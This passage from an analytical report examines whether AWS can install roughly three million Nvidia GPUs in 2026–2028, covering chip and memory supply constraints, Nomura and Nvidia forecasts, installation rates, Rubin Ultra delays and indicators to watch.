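Amazon usually answers local critics by saying that its data centers bring jobs, tax revenue and better infrastructure. It expects up to 750 permanent jobs in northwest Louisiana, or one for every $24 million it plans to invest. *Amazon plans $12B Louisiana data center complex* (Tomich, 2026) reports that the governor said in February there would be more than 6,200 jobs, when Amazon expected 540 permanent jobs at the data centers and 1,710 others in the community. Construction jobs may account for much of the difference.

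Some communities have refused anyway. In August 2025, Tucson's city council voted unanimously against annexing land for Project Blue, a data center that local documents had linked to AWS, after residents objected to the amount of water and electricity it would use. Charlotte, North Carolina, has extended its moratorium on new data centers by 11 months, Bisnow reports.

AWS can usually look for land elsewhere, but a new site needs its own permits and grid connection. If a town rejects a campus in 2027, AWS is unlikely to have a replacement of the same scale running by the end of 2028 unless it leases a building that already has power.

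## Getting the chips delivered, and checking progress

In 2027, AWS will need roughly 17% to 30% of Nvidia's likely data-center output, while Nvidia can't make enough GPUs for all its customers. Shortages of memory and other parts were the main limit on Nvidia's output in late 2026. AWS began renting out Rubin systems on December 1, but it hasn't published how many GPUs it has installed under the plan, so outsiders have to judge its progress from indirect figures.

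### From wafer to rack

A GPU starts on a wafer, a disc of silicon 30 centimeters across. TSMC builds up the circuits on it layer by layer, which takes months, and then cuts it into dies. A wafer has room for roughly 60 dies of the size Nvidia uses. The three million GPUs contain about 6.6 million dies in the early-weighted mix and 8.0 million in the late-weighted one, which has more four-die Rubin Ultras:

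6.6 million ÷ 60 = 110,000 wafers
8.0 million ÷ 60 ≈ 133,000 wafers

The real number will be higher, because some dies on every wafer have defects.

The next step is advanced packaging. In a process called CoWoS, TSMC mounts the GPU dies and their memory side by side on a base with wiring much finer than a circuit board can carry. The package then goes onto a substrate, a small layered board that connects it to the rest of the server.

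Other companies make the high-bandwidth memory (HBM). They stack memory chips and connect them vertically, and a flaw in one layer can ruin the stack. Rubin uses the newest version, HBM4.

Finally, Foxconn and other manufacturers put the GPUs into racks with CPUs, switches, power supplies and liquid cooling. A missing part at this stage can delay a machine worth $7.8 million.

Nvidia is paying to expand nearly all of these stages. *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity* (Uko, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the company announced deals with six suppliers for capacity that will arrive in 2027 and 2028. Some of that capacity will come too late to help AWS much. In November, NVIDIA (2026) announced that Kinsus, a Taiwanese substrate maker, would start production under a new agreement in the second half of 2027 but aimed to reach the full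 extra capacity only in the third quarter of 2028. AWS would then have a few months before the end of 2028 to install and start running any GPUs built on those substrates.

### What limits output

Nomura, a Japanese investment bank, expects TSMC to have enough CoWoS packaging capacity for about 2.0 million wafers in 2027, nearly 80% more than in 2026. But it expects output of only 1.81 million because HBM, CPUs, circuit boards and substrates will run short (杨, 2026, *受零部件缺货影响，野村下调Rubin出货目标19%*). If Nomura is right, about a tenth of that capacity will go unused, and adding more wouldn't produce more GPUs.

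Packaging was probably still part of the problem in late 2026. EconoTimes' *Nomura Shifts Nvidia Rubin Deliveries to 2027 as SpaceX Plans Compute Expansion* (2026), which covers the same research, lists tight packaging capacity alongside HBM4 stacks that fail too often and the difficulty of cooling denser racks.

Nvidia has responded to the memory shortage by using less memory. It cut the memory attached to the CPUs in Vera Rubin systems because it expected memory makers to allocate it too little in 2027, according to the research firm TrendForce, cited in Telecompaper's *Nvidia adjusts Vera CPU design to address memory supply shortfalls*. Li (2026) reported in *Nvidia tests leaner Rubin Ultra memory designs* that in August Nvidia was also testing versions of Rubin Ultra with much less memory.

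AWS's target would be easier to reach if Nvidia put less memory in each Rubin Ultra, but each of those GPUs would be less useful. At 1,024 gigabytes, one Rubin Ultra uses as much HBM as 3.6 Rubins. The late-weighted mix needs 1.6 billion gigabytes in total, nearly two-thirds of it for Rubin Ultras. If each Rubin Ultra had 576 gigabytes instead, the total would fall to about 1.15 billion. Nvidia could then build more GPUs from the same HBM supply, but customers would need more of them to hold a large model.

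By 2028, the bottleneck may have shifted from chips to data centers. Nomura expects packaging output to rise another 29% that year but AI server shipments to rise only about 3%. Of the 79.7 GW of planned AI data centers it tracks worldwide, it considers only about 37 GW confirmed or on schedule. If other companies' sites run late, AWS should find it easier to get GPUs for its own.

### Nvidia's forecasts and AWS's share

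According to 권 (2026), in *아마존, 엔비디아 GPU 200만개 추가…엔비디아 "내년 더 성장"*, Nvidia forecast in August that its revenue would grow about 70% in fiscal 2028, which ends in January 2028. The forecast already allowed for limited supply, and it was higher than the roughly 45% the market had expected.

Kress raised the forecast to 75% on November 17 (Wheatley, 2026, *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations*). The improvement is larger than the five-percentage-point increase suggests, because fiscal 2027 revenue, the base for the forecast, was also higher than expected. Kress partly credited better supply (刘, 2026, *英伟达财报电话会*).

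Kress was interim chief executive at the time because Huang had resigned five days earlier. The board reinstated Huang on November 22. On December 1, Kress repeated the 75% forecast and said demand still exceeded supply, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia CFO Reaffirms 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue-Growth Outlook After Huang’s Return* (2026). Oreskovic's *Nvidia says Q4 sales—the first Jensen-free quarter—will beat Wall Street targets* (2026) noted that Nvidia also postponed its detailed quarterly filing. Outsiders therefore had less information than usual to check the numbers against.

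Fiscal 2028 nearly coincides with 2027, the busiest year of AWS's plan, so the forecast gives a rough idea of AWS's share. NVIDIA reported revenue of $96.2 billion for its second quarter and $115.8 billion for its third, and it expects about $130 billion in the fourth. Assuming about $80 billion for the first:

Fiscal 2027: 80 + 96.2 + 115.8 + 130 = $422 billion
Fiscal 2028: $422 billion × 1.75 ≈ $739 billion

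Data center sales made up 93% of revenue in the third quarter, and the same share of $739 billion would be about $690 billion. The GPUs AWS needs in 2027 would cost an estimated $115 billion to $173 billion as complete systems, or 17% to 25% of that $690 billion.

Nvidia seems to have reserved enough parts to reach the forecast. Its supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in three months, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Nvidia expects a gross margin of 72% to 73%, so $739 billion of sales would cost it about $200 billion to produce. The commitments equal nearly two years of costs at that level, but suppliers could still deliver late.

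Counting racks gives a higher share. The table uses Nomura's forecasts for NVL72 shipments and the steady delivery schedules worked out earlier.

| | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| NVL72 racks, all customers | 60,000 | 75,000 |
| GPUs in those racks | 4.3 million | 5.4 million |
| AWS's GPUs, on Amazon's dates | 0.43 million (10%) | 1.57 million (29%) |
| AWS's GPUs, on Nvidia's dates | 0.85 million (20%) | 1.57 million (29%) |

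These percentages are somewhat too high, because Nvidia also sells GPUs in other forms, including the eight-GPU servers that AWS rents out.

Nomura's forecast of who will buy the racks is harder to reconcile with AWS's plan. Nomura expects SpaceX, which now owns xAI, and the neoclouds to take 55% to 60% of the racks in 2027. That would leave 2.2 to 2.4 million GPUs for all other buyers. AWS's 1.57 million would be about two-thirds or more of those, with Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle sharing the rest.

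Those numbers don't fit together as they stand. AWS may put many of its GPUs in other kinds of server or receive more of them in 2028, or Nomura may be overestimating the newcomers. The last explanation seems quite possible, since the largest cloud companies still accounted for 56% of Nvidia's data-center revenue in the quarter to October 2026.

Nvidia's way of rationing GPUs could also delay AWS. According to 刘's account of the November call, Nvidia charges all customers the same prices and gives priority to those with sites and funding ready. AWS can raise the money, but if one of its buildings runs late, Nvidia may send the GPUs to another customer. AWS would then have to wait for a later shipment as well as for the building.

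### One GPU every 32 seconds

The three years from 2026 to 2028 contain about 94.7 million seconds, which gives the average pace of the plan:

94.7 million seconds ÷ 3 million GPUs ≈ 32 seconds per GPU

The pace has to be faster in 2027, when AWS needs to install about 1.57 million GPUs, or one every 20 seconds.

Millward reported Jassy's October figure as one AI accelerator about every 14 seconds, or about 2.25 million a year. That looks more than twice as fast as the plan requires, but it includes Amazon's own Trainium chips.

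If GPUs made up half of the accelerators AWS installed in October, a larger share than in the year to early 2026, AWS was installing a GPU every 28 seconds, or about 1.1 million a year. That rate is enough for the three-year average but well short of what 2027 requires. If GPUs were still half of the total in 2027, AWS would have to install an accelerator every 10 seconds that year to stay on schedule.

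Installation doesn't seem to have sped up much during 2026. Amazon installed 2.1 million chips in the year to early 2026, or one every 15 seconds. The rate in October was only about 7% higher, though both figures are rounded. The newer chips do more work, so AWS's computing power probably grew faster than its chip count.

The 14-second figure also allows a rough check of the plan's first eight months. If AWS kept up that pace from April through November, it installed about 1.5 million accelerators. To meet Amazon's schedule, AWS needed about 380,000 of them, or a quarter, to be GPUs from the plan. To meet Nvidia's, it needed about 710,000, or nearly half. GPUs could plausibly have made up either share, but some of them probably came from older orders. Jassy also didn't say what period the figure covered, or whether customers were already using the chips.

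### Rubin arrives at AWS

Since December 1, AWS customers have been able to rent Rubin GPUs in complete 72-GPU systems or in smaller servers. AWS calls this general availability, meaning the product has left the trial stage. That status doesn't show how many machines AWS has, and Buck gave no number in the announcement.

AWS was slightly behind some of its rivals in getting Vera Rubin racks. In mid-November, secwatch.observer's summary of Nvidia's results listed CoreWeave, Google, Microsoft, Oracle and Nebius as having them, but not AWS. A gap of a few weeks makes little difference to a plan that runs to the end of 2028.

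AWS can't have received many Rubins by then, because Nvidia had only just begun shipping them in volume. Rubin systems brought in nearly $20 billion in the quarter to October:

$20 billion ÷ $108,300 per GPU ≈ 185,000 GPUs

If AWS got a fifth of them, it had about 37,000, or a little over 1% of the three million.

Nomura has also cut its forecast of Rubin supply in 2026 by 19%, from 2.02 million chips to 1.63 million, and expects some racks due in late 2026 to arrive in early 2027. The forecast must count chips produced rather than machines delivered, because 1.63 million Rubins in finished systems would cost about $177 billion. That is more than Nvidia's $20 billion of Rubin sales to October and its entire forecast revenue for the following quarter combined.

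The delay looks modest for AWS. If AWS was due a fifth of the missing 390,000 chips, about 78,000 of its GPUs would arrive later than planned. Nomura cut its 2026 forecast by only 2,000 racks and raised its 2027 forecast by 9,000, so it expects Nvidia to make up the lost time.

### The doubts about Rubin Ultra

Rubin Ultra is a bigger concern. In July 2026, SemiAnalysis reported that Kyber, the 144-GPU rack designed for it, had slipped from 2027 to 2028. *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (James, 2026) attributes the delay to trouble with the midplane, a large circuit board inside the rack. Nvidia had also dropped a stopgap after customers objected. ServerNews' *NVIDIA откладывает выпуск стоек Kyber на год и отказывается от архитектуры NVL72×2* (2026) identifies it as NVL72×2, a name that suggests two linked 72-GPU racks.

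*Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact* (Tu, 2026) reported that Nvidia denied the delay and that its suppliers in Taiwan expected little effect on the chips themselves. A week later, Huang promised large quantities of Vera Rubin systems and Nvidia said its roadmap was intact, but Huang didn't address the reported delay, according to *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin* (Shilov, 2026). In November, Nvidia still planned to launch Rubin Ultra in 2027.

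SemiAnalysis and Nvidia could both be right if Rubin Ultra launches in 2027 in the existing 72-GPU rack and the 144-GPU Kyber rack follows in 2028. AWS could then still install three million GPUs, but it would need twice as many racks for its Rubin Ultras as it would with Kyber, and customers with very large models would have to wait for a machine that joins 144 GPUs. If AWS waited for Kyber, it would have at most a year to install up to a million GPUs in an unfamiliar rack.

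A delay beyond 2028 would hurt much more, because replacing the Rubin Ultras with Rubins would cut the late-weighted mix's computing power by about a quarter.

### Signs to watch through 2028

The most useful figure AWS could disclose is the number of GPUs it has installed since March 2026, split by generation. Without it, readers have to combine several weaker signs of progress.

GPU rental prices are probably the hardest to interpret. On the November call, Kress said customers renewing long contracts for Hopper GPUs, the H100's generation, were paying up to twice the original price, and that rental prices for Blackwell Ultra had risen by more than 60% since its launch. That supports Amazon's view that GPUs keep earning revenue for five years or more. But "up to twice" describes the most extreme case, and Nvidia benefits when buyers believe its old chips hold their value.

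High rents raise AWS's income, but they also mean that new GPUs aren't arriving fast enough to meet demand. Falling rents could mean that the plan is on schedule or that customers are losing interest. If rents fall while customers still have to book weeks ahead, new supply is the likelier cause. A customer can check the wait by looking up the earliest start date AWS offers for a Capacity Block.

| Sign | On time | Late | Cut back | How it can mislead |
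|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's purchase obligations for 2027 and 2028 | Up by tens of billions of dollars | Amounts move into 2029 | Amounts for 2028 shrink before they fall due | Omits orders Amazon can cancel; includes energy and films |
| Power AWS adds | At least 5 GW a year in 2026 and 2027 | About 4 GW a year | AWS abandons its target of doubling | Also serves Trainium and ordinary servers |
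| Installation rate | An AI chip every 10 seconds or so in 2027 | Still 14 seconds in mid-2027 | Slows while Nvidia's other customers get more | Includes Trainium |
| GPU rents and waiting times | Rents ease, waits shorten gradually | Both keep rising | Rents collapse and GPUs are free at once | List prices can differ greatly from contract prices |
| Rubin Ultra's launch | AWS rents it out by early 2028 | First rentals after mid-2028 | AWS drops it without ordering other GPUs instead | Large shipments may follow months after a launch |
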